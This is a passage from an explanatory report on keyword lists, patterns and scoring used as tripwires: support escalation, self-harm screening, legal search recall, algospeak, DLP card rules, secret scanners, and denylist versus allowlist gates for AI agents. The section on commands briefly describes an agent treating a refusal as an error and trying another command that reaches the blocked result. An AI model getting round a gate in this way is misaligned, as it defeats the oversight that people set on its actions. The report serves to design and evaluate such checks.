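Customer support chatbots also hand conversations to people, usually for less serious reasons. Twilio's *Escalate to a human agent* suggests a handoff when a customer asks for a human, when the agent has failed twice, when the conversation is about a billing dispute or account security, or when the customer is frustrated. Twilio puts these conditions in the model's instructions and lets the model recognise them. A word rule could detect requests for a human well, but would be much worse at detecting frustration or distress.

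A customer who asks for a human wants the software to understand the request. People usually ask in a limited number of ways, and the company can tell them which word to type. A customer can try again if the rule misses "get me someone real", and an employee loses a minute if it is triggered by mistake, as with "your human agent was lovely yesterday".

Word lists can miss distress because people may not state it, and may even try to hide it or use coded words. If a rule misses someone's message, that person may not write again. A rule that looks for alarming words could flag "This router will be the death of me", which is probably a joke, and miss "I won't need the account after Friday", which could be a reason for concern.

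A language model can consider the whole message, but it still makes both kinds of error. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) describes a system that labels a text safe, unsafe or in need of escalation. It asks a model the same question repeatedly and discards a label once another is clearly more common among the answers. If several labels remain when the system reaches its query limit, or if "escalate" is the only one left, the text goes to a second model, then a third, and finally to a clinician.

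A single query to one model wrongly flagged 15.9% of safe texts. The repeated queries reduced this to 9.5%, with a similar rate of missed danger. The evidence is limited in several ways:

- The test had only 161 texts, so the improvement amounts to ten texts at most.
- The texts were chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm, not messages from patients.
- The error rates leave out texts that the system escalated.

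A second test used 250 Reddit posts. It counted every post from a suicide forum as unsafe and every post from forums on depression, anxiety and similar subjects as safe. Some of the "safe" posts may well have expressed suicidal thoughts, in which case the system was right to flag them.

Karnam and Joshi didn't test a keyword list, so we can't tell from their results how much better a model would be, but the results do show that a model wouldn't solve the problem of false alarms. If one text in 100 were dangerous, a model with a 9.5% false positive rate could catch every dangerous text and more than 90% of its alarms would still be false. A crisis service may accept that, because a missed warning can lead to a death, but it would need enough clinicians to read the alarms.

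### Wrong removals and wrong escalations

A moderation system can remove flagged text automatically or send it to a person. At the 2017 lexicon's precision of 5%, automatic removal would delete 19 non-hateful tweets for every hateful one. Hartmann and colleagues write that wrong removals silence people who are answering abuse or using their own dialect, and that the affected groups may censor themselves or leave the platform.

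Escalation leaves those 19 tweets online but takes up reviewers' time. Tonneau and colleagues assume that three people check each tweet, each at a rate of 100 an hour. Finding one hateful tweet among 20 matches would then take 36 minutes of work, or $12 at their assumed US wage of $20 an hour. With one reviewer per tweet, it would take 12 minutes and cost $4.

Platforms can also act automatically on clear cases and send only scores near the threshold to a person. Jigsaw advises against using Perspective without human oversight. A simple word rule cannot pick out borderline cases, because it either matches or doesn't.

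The school cases show that reviewers' time isn't always the main cost of a wrong escalation. The earlier condition for a worthwhile alarm, *p* × *c* × *M* > *V*, compares the loss that a review is expected to prevent with the cost of the review. A false alarm, which has probability 1 − *p*, may also harm someone who posed no danger. If *H* is the average harm, the condition becomes

*p* × *c* × *M* > *V* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

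*H* is close to zero for a developer who answers a needless question about deleting a folder, but for a pupil it may include the exposure of a private message or a visit from the police. At a precision of about one-third, as in Lawrence, there are roughly two false alerts with that risk for every real one. A school can reduce *H* by letting a counsellor read the message in context and dismiss the alert quietly, but laws that require a report to the police limit this option.

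## Missed cases: the same thing said or done in other words

A word list can miss a case even when nobody is trying to hide anything. The customer who wrote "my solicitor will be in touch" used a word for "lawyer" that the list's author hadn't thought of.

### How seldom two people choose the same word

*The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five subject areas. In every area, two people favoured the same word less than 20% of the time. In simulations, a program that recognised only its designer's favourite word failed 80% to 90% of the time in many common situations.

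A designer who knew the most popular word would do better, but would still miss more than half of people's choices. If each word *i* has a share *p*ᵢ of all choices, the chance that two people choose the same word is the sum of the squares *p*ᵢ². The largest share can't exceed the square root of that sum, so with agreement below 20%, the most popular word covers less than about 45% of choices.

Suppose 30% of customers who threaten legal action write "lawyer", 20% "solicitor", 15% "attorney", 10% "sue" and 5% "court", while the other 20% each use wording that no one else uses. Two of these customers would use the same word about 17% of the time. A list with only "lawyer" catches 30% of the threats, and one with all five words catches 80%. After that, each new entry catches almost nothing. Longer lists are still worth having. In a passage Durusau quotes on a blog about information retrieval,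 Furnas and colleagues report that generous lists of alternative names made users three to five times as successful, and that designers almost always supply too few.

Participants in the study named objects, whereas a long message gives a keyword list several chances to match. People in conversation also adopt each other's words. Brennan, a researcher at Stony Brook, summarised five experiments and concluded that word choice varies greatly between conversations but little within one, because the partners settle on shared terms. People often adopt a computer's terms too, so if a chatbot offers to "connect you to an agent", many customers will probably ask for an "agent". This adaptation doesn't help with a customer's first message, or with text written for somebody else.

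### The lawyers who thought they had found 75%

The best-known measurement of this problem comes from a lawsuit. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) tested searches of just under 40,000 documents, roughly 350,000 pages, that a large company had collected for its defence. Blair (1996) later explained in *STAIRS Redux* that the case was a $237 million dispute over the construction of BART, the San Francisco area's rail network. The search software, IBM's STAIRS, could find words anywhere in a document, alone or in combination. IBM claimed that its internal studies had shown recall of 80% to 90%.

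The company's two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned the requests into searches. The lawyers rated every retrieved document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. They had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and a request was complete only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

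Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so the researchers sampled the parts where misses were most likely. If a successful search had required four words, for example, they sampled documents that contained three of the words but not the fourth, and did the same for the other partial combinations. The lawyers rated these samples without knowing that they weren't search results.

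Over the 40 requests measured, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one request reached the 75% that the lawyers wanted. True recall was probably lower, because any relevant documents outside the sampled parts of the collection weren't counted as misses.

### What the missed documents said

For one request about an accident, the searches combined "accident" with the names of people and places, but many relevant documents called it an "event", "incident", "situation", "problem" or "difficulty", often without any of the names. Critics wrote "accident", while people involved, and perhaps to blame, tended to write something like "unfortunate situation". The searches were therefore worst at finding documents by the people whose accounts might matter most.

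Adding the missing words "situation" and "problem" to the search would have returned a mass of irrelevant documents, because both words occur in all kinds of business letters. Some relevant documents had no words for a search to match. The minutes of one meeting about the accident began with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. Other relevant documents described conditions before the accident and so could not mention it.

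Technical subjects were no easier. Some documents described a device with the phrase "trap correction", while others called it a "wire warp" or a "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and engineers who tested it in another city called it the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing these terms and stopped only because they ran out of time. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

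Searches for general terms also missed documents that used only specific ones. A search for "steel quantity" didn't find documents that only counted girders and beams. A rule for "personal data" would similarly miss a message that contains a name, a home address and a date of birth.

### Why the lawyers did not notice

The lawyers saw only the documents that the searches returned, and about four in five of those were useful. Blair calls this the "fallacy of abundance", a phrase from an earlier researcher, Don Swanson, which means that finding a lot on a subject makes it seem that little remains hidden.

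The lawyers' knowledge of the case didn't stop their searches from missing documents. They gave almost identical ratings when Blair and Maron showed them the same documents again, but recognising an important document is much easier than remembering that it exists, and nobody could remember 350,000 pages. When a lawyer personally repeated five of the paralegals' searches, average recall was 15.2% instead of 10.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

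Blair and Maron also tested whether the lawyers had mistaken high precision for high recall. When a lawyer accepted the first results without revision, precision was 85.4%, only slightly above the average for all requests, and this difference could also be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the lawyers were badly wrong about recall but doesn't show exactly what misled them.

The owner of a tripwire has the same one-sided view, because confirmed alarms provide no information about misses.

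### Requiring two words instead of one

Blair and Maron blamed the low recall partly on the need to keep the number of results manageable. Some single words returned more than 10,000 documents, so the searchers required other words to appear too, and each requirement excluded some relevant documents.

In their example, a searcher thinks of one suitable word with a probability of 60% and a second with a probability of 50%. A relevant document contains the first word with a probability of 70% and the second with a probability of 60%. The chance that a search for both words finds the document is

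0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126, or about 13%

With five required words and a probability of 70% at every step, the chance of a match falls to about 3% (0.7^10). This is too pessimistic, because it assumes that the words occur independently, while words on the same subject tend to appear together. A searcher can also run several searches. But adding a required word can never increase recall, which matters for tripwires because requiring several matches is an obvious way to reduce false alarms.

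Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, searched instruction files that developers write for coding agents, looking for sentences that forbid one part of a program to use code from another. Their broad pattern matched 1,645 sentences, of which 22% were such rules. A stricter pattern, which required both a word of restriction, such as "never", and a word for importing code, matched only 952 sentences, of which 28% were rules.

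The stricter pattern removed 42% of the matches but raised precision by only six percentage points. It also missed 29 of the 148 sentences (20%) behind the rules that the researchers later checked. These developers wanted the agents to understand them, so they had no reason to avoid any particular word.

The real miss rate is probably higher than 20%, because the count left out sentences that the broad pattern missed. A developer might write "the menus have no business knowing about the database", which states a rule without "never", "only" or "import". Ghimire and Damian kept the broad pattern and had a language model sort its matches, and a person then reviewed every rule the model extracted.

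### How much a broader search recovers

Gerard Salton, a leading researcher on text search, disputed Blair and Maron's conclusions in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986). He argued that 20% recall with 75% precision was normal for narrow searches, and that searchers could find more relevant documents by accepting more irrelevant ones. In Medlars, a medical literature service with over 700,000 documents, narrow searches had 19% recall and 80% precision. Broad searches had 89% recall and 20% precision, and returned only 500 to 600 documents each.

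Medlars searches used subject terms that experts had assigned to each article, which avoided part of the vocabulary problem. Salton's other example is closer to a word list. In a test on 44,000 titles and abstracts from aerospace research, searches for ordinary words had 78% recall and 63% precision.

Salton was right that low recall isn't a fixed property of word searches, but high measured recall can mean that the evaluators didn't look hard for misses. Blair later remarked that a careless evaluator could make a career of reporting good results. Salton's argument also doesn't explain how the lawyers could have known to search more broadly, since they believed they had already found enough.

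A larger test shows the drawback of broad keyword queries. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track* (Oard, Hedin and colleagues, 2008) describes an exercise at the Text Retrieval Conference, a US government programme for comparing search methods. The collection held 6.9 million documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. For each document request, lawyers playing the two sides of an invented case negotiated a keyword query. The table shows averages over 26 requests.

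| Query | Documents found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's first proposal | 3,180 | 4% | 41% |
| Plaintiff's reply | 219,606 | 43% | 23% |
| Final query | 40,402 | 24% | 28% |

The plaintiff's queries matched 69 times as many documents as the defendant's but had only about 12 times the recall, and they still missed more than half of the relevant documents. The final queries did better on documents the assessors considered highly relevant, with an average recall of 33%.

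Recall for the final queries varied widely between requests, from 0.1% to 88%, although the estimates for single requests are imprecise. The organisers also limited the final queries to 100,000 documents, and six requests had more relevant documents than that, so some of the low recall comes from the limit rather than the words.

### Learning the words from examples

A trained classifier doesn't require one person to think of every word. If people label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, the classifier can learn that "difficulty" near a certain date often refers to the accident.

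Technology-assisted review, which usually means a trained classifier, has much better reported results than keyword queries. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) cites results from the 2009 round of the same legal exercise, on 569,034 emails. Recall was roughly 70% to 87%, and precision was roughly 67% to 88%. Only 0.3% to 1.5% of the emails were relevant.

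Cormack and Grossman also reanalysed a recent comparison on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. A generative AI tool had 88% recall and 29% precision. A classifier trained on 2,000 labelled documents did about equally well, and its users could raise recall by accepting more irrelevant documents. Training and running the classifier took eight seconds once the documents had been converted into numerical form.

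Neither test directly measures the advantage over keywords. The 2008 and 2009 rounds used different documents and requests, and the opioid comparison included no keyword search. People also disagree about what is relevant. In the opioid case, the first reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that a senior expert accepted, so a method can appear to miss documents because it learned from someone who disagreed with the person checking the results.

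Finding enough training examples is harder for agent actions than for legal documents. A law firm can label 2,000 documents and expect to find dozens of relevant ones. At the 0.1% base rate in the earlier example, 2,000 agent actions would contain about two dangerous ones, which is too few to learn from. The developers would have to add planted cases, and the classifier would learn the vocabulary of whoever wrote them.

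### Vocabulary that changes under moderation

The documents in a lawsuit are finished before anyone searches them. On social media, people notice which posts disappear and change how they write.

Instagram began restricting tags that promote eating disorders in 2012, blocking searches for some and putting warnings on others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *#thyghgapp*, examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had moved to variants of the restricted tags, and that these variants grew more complex over time. The restrictions covered particular tags, so each new variant remained usable until Instagram noticed and added it.

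Participation and support for disordered eating were 15% to 30% higher in the communities that used the variants, and their posts contained more references to self-harm. The restrictions didn't necessarily make anyone worse, because the most committed users may have been the most willing to learn new tags, while others left. But a moderator who counted only the original tags would have seen a decline and could have mistaken it for success.

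Besides altering spelling, people substitute other words for those they expect moderation software to react to. These substitutes are called "algospeak". For example, "unalive" means "kill" or "die". Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators, who used such words to avoid restrictions they considered unjustified, for example on videos about being a lesbian, while making sure their intended audience could still find the videos.

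These creators were reacting to false alarms, or to the fear of them. A list that flags too much harmless speech can therefore miss more real cases, because it gives ordinary users a reason to spread the substitutes. Someone in real distress may then write "unalive" out of habit, and a crisis list that contains only "kill myself" and "suicide" will miss the message.

Adding the new word to the list helps only while people keep using it, and it can cause new false alarms. "Unalive" has hardly any other meaning, so adding it should cause few. If a community instead uses the name of a fruit or an animal, the list's owner has to accept either missed cases or false alarms on recipes and pet photographs.

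### Other languages and mixed messages

A keyword list in one language misses nearly everything written in another. An English list won't match "abogado", the most common Spanish word for a lawyer, when a Spanish-speaking customer mentions one.

A translated list still misses cases, because languages build words differently. In German, a customer may call a lawyer "Anwalt", "Rechtsanwalt" or, for a woman, "Anwältin", but a whole-word rule for "Anwalt" matches only the first. Turkish adds endings for possession and grammatical role, so "my lawyer" is the single word "avukatım", which a whole-word rule for "avukat" misses. Matching the start of the word catches "avukatım" but not "Rechtsanwalt".

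Putting all the languages into one list creates false alarms. "Die" is one of the German words for "the", so a combined list that includes the English crisis word "die" would fire on most longer German messages. The software could detect the language first and apply only the matching list, but this fails when people switch languages within a message (code-switching). In "Please cancel the contract, sonst rufe ich meinen Anwalt an", the second half means "or I'll call my lawyer". Software that classifies the message as English checks it only against the English list and finds nothing. The language of a short message is also hard to detect, and many support messages are short.

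### Different commands with the same effect

Commands have stricter grammar than human languages, but they have a vocabulary problem too. An operating system comes with many programs whose functions overlap. A program for one purpose often has an option that does something else, and a script can carry out almost any operation under a name its author made up. To write a complete list, someone would need to know every program on the computer, including those installed later.

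*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) tested 1,709 denylists from real projects and found that 69.0% to 98.6% were incomplete, meaning another command could do something the list was supposed to prevent.

Such a miss can happen without an attacker. A model has learned from many programmers' code, so it may choose a command that the list's author never uses. An agent may also treat a refusal as an ordinary error and try another method, particularly if the gate returns only "command not permitted". A message that explains the rule's purpose, such as "do not delete customer files", gives a cooperative agent a reason to stop but doesn't force it to.

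Rule writers sometimes deliberately leave a program off the list because it is often useful and rarely dangerous, so listing it would cause many false alarms.

### What happens to an action that nobody listed

Every list is incomplete, so the important difference between a denylist and an allowlist is what happens to the actions its author forgot. The assumption in the table is that a gate with a denylist runs all unlisted actions, while a gate with an allowlist sends them to a person.

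| Forgotten action | Denylist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | runs | waits for a person |
| Harmless | runs | waits for a person |

A denylist's author has to think of every dangerous action, because leaving one out can let the agent do serious harm. If an allowlist's author forgets a harmless action, the agent just asks a human about it. An ask-list has the same weakness as a denylist if unmatched actions run by default.

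Dangerous mistakes are also easier to find in an allowlist than in a denylist. In an allowlist, they are entries that permit too much, like the rule `git *` in the earlier example, and a reviewer can question each entry. The reviewer may still miss some if they don't know everything a permitted program can do. A denylist's dangerous mistakes are missing entries, which a reviewer can't find by reading the list.

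An allowlist's drawback is that it interrupts people more often. In the earlier example, the company's tripwire checks 10,000 actions a day and catches 9 of the 10 dangerous ones, with about 200 false alarms. An allowlist that covered 95% of the harmless actions would send the other 500 or so to a human, which would take more than eight hours a day at a minute each. If no entry covered a dangerous action, the allowlist would stop all ten, one more than the tripwire, but with about 300 more false alarms.

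Switching to an allowlist looks much better if the blocklist catches fewer dangerous actions than its owner believes. At the 11.6% recall Yang measured for a narrow blocklist, the blocklist would catch about one of the ten dangerous actions, and the allowlist would catch about nine more.

To cut the needless questions to 200, the allowlist would have to cover 98% of harmless actions. This is difficult because harmless actions also take many forms. A few common commands make up much of an agent's work, but the rest consists of many rare ones, each of which needs its own entry. Broad patterns reduce the number of entries but, like a denylist, can let harmful actions through.

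An allowlist is also practical only where harmless cases have a limited number of forms. A company can list the commands its build process needs or the addresses an agent may send data to, but it can't list every harmless sentence a customer might write. A support desk that screens free text therefore has to look for signs of trouble and accept that it will miss some customers who use other words.

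## Patterns with extra checks in data loss prevention

Data loss prevention (DLP) software scans emails, files and uploads for sensitive data leaving an organisation, then warns the sender, blocks the transfer or refers the case to staff. It relies on regularities in the data. Every payment card number, for example, has a limited range of lengths and satisfies a known arithmetic rule, whereas customers can threaten legal action in many different ways. A DLP rule usually adds further checks to a pattern, because the pattern alone would raise too many false alarms.

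### A card-number rule, step by step

Microsoft's *Credit card number* gives the definition that Purview, Microsoft's DLP product, uses for payment cards. The rule works in four steps:

1. It looks for 14 to 19 digits, with or without separators. Many order numbers and parcel-tracking numbers also fit.
2. It applies the Luhn check, a calculation that every valid card number passes.
3. It looks within 300 characters for an expiry date or a supporting keyword, such as "Visa", "cardholder" or "security code".
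4. It assigns a confidence level, which is high if it found supporting evidence and low if it found only a number that passes the Luhn check.

The rule also ignores the reserved card numbers that financial institutions use for testing.

The Luhn check doubles every second digit, moving left from the second-to-last, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the remaining digits, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of ten. The table shows each step for 4861.

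| Digit | 4 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After doubling | 8 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| After subtracting 9 where needed | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The total is 20, so 4861 passes. Changing the last digit to 2 makes the total 21, which fails. For any earlier digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits makes the total a multiple of ten, so the check removes about nine in ten random digit strings of any length. Correctly typed card numbers all pass, because issuers choose the last digit to make them pass.

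Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 long digit strings in a company's outgoing mail are card numbers, and that supporting evidence appears near 80% of the card numbers and 5% of the other strings.

| Checks | Card numbers found | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Digits and Luhn | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| Digits, Luhn and supporting evidence | 80 | about 50 | 62% |

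Requiring supporting evidence improves precision but misses a fifth of the card numbers. It also helps only if that evidence rarely appears near other numbers. Microsoft's keyword list includes "transaction number" and "reference number", which an accounts department may write next to every payment reference. If every false match had such a phrase nearby, precision at high confidence would be about 7%.

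### What the confidence level means

Purview stores high, medium and low confidence as 85, 75 and 65. According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types*, the level reflects how much supporting evidence the software found. The numbers are not probabilities, and the share of real card numbers among high-confidence matches still depends on how common real card numbers are in the scanned data.

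The response can depend on the confidence level. Microsoft suggests restrictive actions, such as blocking, for high-confidence matches and notifications for low-confidence ones. An agent's gate could similarly hold an action for human review after a high-confidence match and only log low-confidence matches.

Microsoft also recommends requiring about 5 to 10 matches at high confidence but 20 or more at low confidence. A message with one order number that happens to pass the Luhn check then won't trigger the rule, but a large export of orders still will, because about 20 of every 200 random numbers of the right length pass the check.

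The distance limit works less well in long tables. If each row of a card list takes up 60 characters, the heading "Card number" is within 300 characters of only the first five rows or so. Numbers in later rows get low confidence unless each row has other supporting evidence, such as an expiry date. Microsoft's *Configure pattern-based sensitive data detection* therefore suggests a looser distance setting for large tables, but warns that accepting a keyword anywhere in a document causes too many false positives.

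In February 2026 Microsoft removed relaxed proximity matching from all of Purview's built-in rules to reduce false positives. Microsoft warned that some content would no longer match, in a notice that appears in Pupuweb's *Removing support for relaxed proximity matching in out-of-box sensitive information types* (2026). Customers who need relaxed matching have to write their own rules.

### Numbers without a checksum

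An Australian bank account number has 6 to 10 digits and no checksum, according to Microsoft's *Sensitive information types in Exchange Server*. Many phone numbers and invoice numbers have the same form, as does a date written as 20261205. Microsoft still gives a match on this rule 85% confidence, the same as for a card number that passes the Luhn check and has a keyword nearby.

Argentina's national identity number has the form 12.345.678, which is also how Argentines write any eight-digit number. It has no checksum to distinguish it from other numbers, so Purview reports a match only if a keyword such as "DNI" or "Identidad" appears within 250 characters. Purview assigns these matches medium confidence.

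Purview can also compare text with a database of the organisation's actual values, a feature Microsoft calls exact data match. A bank could use this to look for its own customers' account numbers instead of every string of 6 to 10 digits. This should remove most accidental matches, but it finds only values the bank already has on file.

### How accurate secret scanners are

Secret scanners apply similar rules to program code, looking for passwords, access keys and other credentials that developers have left in it. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) tested nine scanners on SecretBench, a collection of 818 public code repositories. People had labelled about 15% of the 97,479 possible secrets in these repositories as real. The table shows six of the scanners.

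| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| "Commercial X" (name withheld) | 86,607 | 25% | 48% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | 67% |

The other three scanners had a precision of about 5% or less and found between 17% and 38% of the secrets. No scanner had both high precision and high recall.

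The ranking is uncertain because SecretBench contains only secrets that Gitleaks or TruffleHog found, which makes these two tools' recall look better than it is. When another scanner reported a real secret outside the benchmark, Basak and colleagues counted it as a false alarm. They also matched some strings only approximately, which probably explains how GitHub's 1,292 correct alerts could count as finding 1,606 different secrets.

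Many of the errors came from loose patterns. One pattern matched anything that ended in "key" or "token", including "testkey". Another treated `pwd`, a Unix command that shows the current folder, as a password. Some scanners also measured entropy, which is high when a text uses many different characters in roughly equal proportions. TruffleHog's entropy measure gave "ThisIsAReallyLongString" a higher score than a random-looking string of letters and digits.

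Requiring a keyword nearby didn't always prevent false positives. TruffleHog searched for GitLab tokens by looking for 20 to 22 suitable characters near the word "gitlab", so it reported "add-a-file-using-the-", part of the web address of a GitLab help page.

TruffleHog's precision rose from 6% to 90% when it could check with the issuing service whether a key still worked, and its alerts fell from about 91,000 to 611. Those figures imply that correct alerts also fell, from about 5,400 to 550. Many of the lost correct alerts may have been for expired keys, which are real secrets but no longer dangerous. TruffleHog also doesn't report a working key if it can't reach the service.

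### Later evaluations

A language model can also check what a pattern finds. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), a specially trained Llama 3.1 model classified 3,000 candidates found this way, half of them real secrets. It scored 0.985 on F1, which combines precision and recall. If the model had a recall of 98.5% and a false positive rate of 1.5%, its precision would be about 92% at SecretBench's share of real secrets, and about 40% if one candidate in 100 were real.

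*Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) tested nine scanners on the code that one organisation's web applications sent to visitors' browsers. A language model and a human analyst had found 194 credentials in that code. SecretSifter, Gorijala's own scanner, had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 86.3%. TruffleHog had the second-highest recall, 36.6%, and a precision of 89.9%. Twenty-seven of the credentials (14%) were not found by any of the scanners.

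SecretFinder found 63 credentials but raised 1,402 false alarms, a precision of 4.3%. Its patterns for strings of 32 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f) matched software-generated identifiers. A strict format doesn't guarantee high precision, because harmless data may have the same format.

Gorijala gave four of SecretSifter's competitors extra rules for the most common credential types in the test, so in one respect the comparison favours SecretSifter less than one might fear. But a follow-up paper, *SecretSifter* (2026), reports results for 198 credentials with every scanner at its default settings. Its recall figures imply that SecretFinder, JSluice and Titus, three of the scanners given extra rules in the first test, found exactly as many credentials without them, so it is unclear how much the extra rules contributed.

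### Why fixed prefixes help

The results for individual credential types depend less on the overall ranking. The table shows four types from Gorijala's test.

| Credential | Form | Found by TruffleHog | Found by SecretFinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login tokens (JSON Web Tokens) | three parts, beginning with "eyJ" | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Google API keys | fixed prefix | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Azure API Management keys | 32 hexadecimal characters, no prefix | 0 of 54 | 0 of 54 |
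| Users' passwords | no fixed form | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three passwords are too few to measure recall, but SecretBench shows the same tendency. All nine scanners found a larger share of the private encryption keys, which normally have a standard header, than of the 60 passwords. ggshield found 53% of the keys and 15% of the passwords, though for two other scanners the gap was only about one percentage point.

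GitHub redesigned its access tokens in 2021 to make them easier to find. Many of the old ones were strings of 40 hexadecimal characters, which look the same as the identifiers Git gives to saved versions of code. The new tokens begin with prefixes such as `ghp_`. GitHub chose the underscore because it doesn't occur in Base64, a common way of writing random data as text. The company expected the prefix alone to reduce the false positive rate to 0.5%.

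Each new token also ends with a 32-bit checksum. A random string with the right prefix has less than a one in four billion chance of passing this check, compared with one in ten for the Luhn check. A scanner can verify the checksum without sending the token anywhere.

People choose their own passwords, so a password can be an ordinary word with no prefix or checksum. A rule has to match the context instead, such as the word "password" before an equals sign, but the same context also appears in examples and tests. GitHub uses patterns for secrets with a recognisable structure and AI for those without one, such as passwords, according to its *Clearer names for secret scanning detector types* (2026).

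The AI also needs information about how the code uses a value. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a check that gives a language model selected facts, for example that the code passes the value to a database login. The check removed about 76% of a set of customer-confirmed false alarms. If half of all alerts were false beforehand and the model dismissed no real secrets, this would raise precision from 50% to about 80%. GitHub doesn't report how many real secrets the model dismissed.

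### Keeping the rules usable

A rule's owner can first run it without enforcement and record what it would have done. GitHub tested its AI password detector this way. *Finding leaked passwords with AI* reports that an early version did reasonably well on GitHub's own test cases but failed badly in some customers' repositories, which contained unusual file types. GitHub then rescanned participating repositories with each new version without showing users the results. In some cases false positives fell by 94%, with very few real passwords missed. Such a trial reveals false alarms before they interrupt anyone, but finding misses still requires planted cases or a separate search.

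Exceptions remove known false alarms, as Microsoft's exemption for test card numbers does, but broad exceptions can hide real dangers. The scanner ggshield skipped HTML files to avoid false positives, although HTML was among the five file types with the most secrets in SecretBench. An exception for one known test value is safer than one for a whole file type or folder.

DLP software can also let a sender override a warning after giving a reason. These reasons help the rule's owner only if they distinguish false alarms from other overrides. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* points out that a developer may dismiss an alert about a leaked key because the key no longer works, the team accepts the risk or the alert is blocking other work. An owner who counted all of these as false alarms would underestimate the rule's precision. GitHub lets companies require approval for dismissals,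 and its *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements* describes how to list the requests across an enterprise.

Each rule also needs test cases that should and should not match. For the card rule, these could include:

- a valid number beside "Visa", which should get high confidence
- the same number with no supporting evidence, which should get low confidence
- the same number with one digit changed, which should not match
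- a reserved test number beside "Visa", which should not match.

GitHub reruns its tests after every meaningful change and changes one major thing at a time, so it can tell what caused a difference. It also limits how much a change may reduce recall, and doesn't use a version that exceeds the limit, even if that version removes many false alarms.

Some rules or sources produce no useful alarms. When GitHub scanned its own code, it found more than 20,000 alerts, of which about 18,000 came from five repositories and concerned inactive credentials, many of them made for testing. Staff closed these in bulk within days. They could close an alert this way only if the credential resembled known test data, sat in a repository used only for testing and had never worked. Clearing the other 2,000 or so alerts took most of the nine-month project.

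An owner should be more careful about retiring a whole rule. If a rule has raised 100 alarms and all were false, its true precision could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If each review takes one minute and the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions, a rule with 3% precision would be worth keeping if a missed dangerous action caused more than about 42 minutes of work. An owner may therefore drop a rule about temporary files but keep one about the customer database. Narrowing the pattern is often better than dropping the rule or keeping it unchanged.

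### Which agent actions have a rigid form

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) measured how well patterns find different dangers in the code of MCP servers, which give agents access to outside tools. The 31 patterns already had exceptions for harmless text such as comments and documented example credentials. Kraishan checked 42 matches by hand for each danger in the table.

| What the patterns looked for | Precision |
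|---|---|
| Software dependencies without a fixed version | 93% |
| A caller's access token passed on to another service | 79% |
| Network access without a login | 71% |
| Outgoing requests to unchecked addresses | 71% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 38% |
| Excessively broad permissions | 24% |
| Text that an attacker could get the server to run as a command | 17% |

Precision was highest where the wording itself showed the problem, and lowest where the danger depended on what the program later did with a value. One person labelled all the matches, and the patterns checked stored code instead of live actions, so the exact percentages may not apply to an agent's gate. Patterns that check tool calls should still be more precise when the wording itself shows the problem than when the danger depends on how a value is used later.

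Credentials with a fixed prefix, preferably with a long checksum, are the best candidates for a lexical tripwire. A match shows that a key is present, but not that the agent is misusing it. For example, an agent that publishes code on GitHub has to send GitHub a token. A more useful rule would fire when a GitHub token appears in a request to any address other than GitHub's. Passwords have no recognizable form, so a similar rule couldn't detect them.

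A rule can check a possible card number against its checksum, though this is a weak test. It needs supporting words or a comparison with the company's own records to check an Australian bank account number. Even a perfect match doesn't show whether the customer or an attacker asked for the payment.

A company chooses the names of its **production systems**, the ones that serve real customers, so it can give those names a fixed format. In its guidance for Australian government organisations, Microsoft suggests custom rules for terms relating to sensitive systems and projects. A company could start the name of every production database with an unusual prefix, then require approval when a command contains both the prefix and an operation that changes data. The rule would still miss a command that refers to the database by a numeric address or through a variable.

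Most other actions, including deleting files, sending emails and changing settings, have no comparable format to check, so no checksum can tell a routine deletion from a disastrous one. A company can give a few important folders distinctive names and write rules for those. For other folders, a rule can only send every deletion to a human for approval or rely on a list of folders that the agent may delete.

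## Weighted word scores and adapting senders in spam filtering

Spam, like a file deletion, has no checksum to identify it, and nearly every word in it also appears in ordinary mail. Spam filter developers therefore stopped looking for one decisive word and began adding up many weaker clues. If the same method were applied to an agent, an action would go to a person when its total score reached a threshold, rather than whenever a listed word appeared.

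### From one word to a sum

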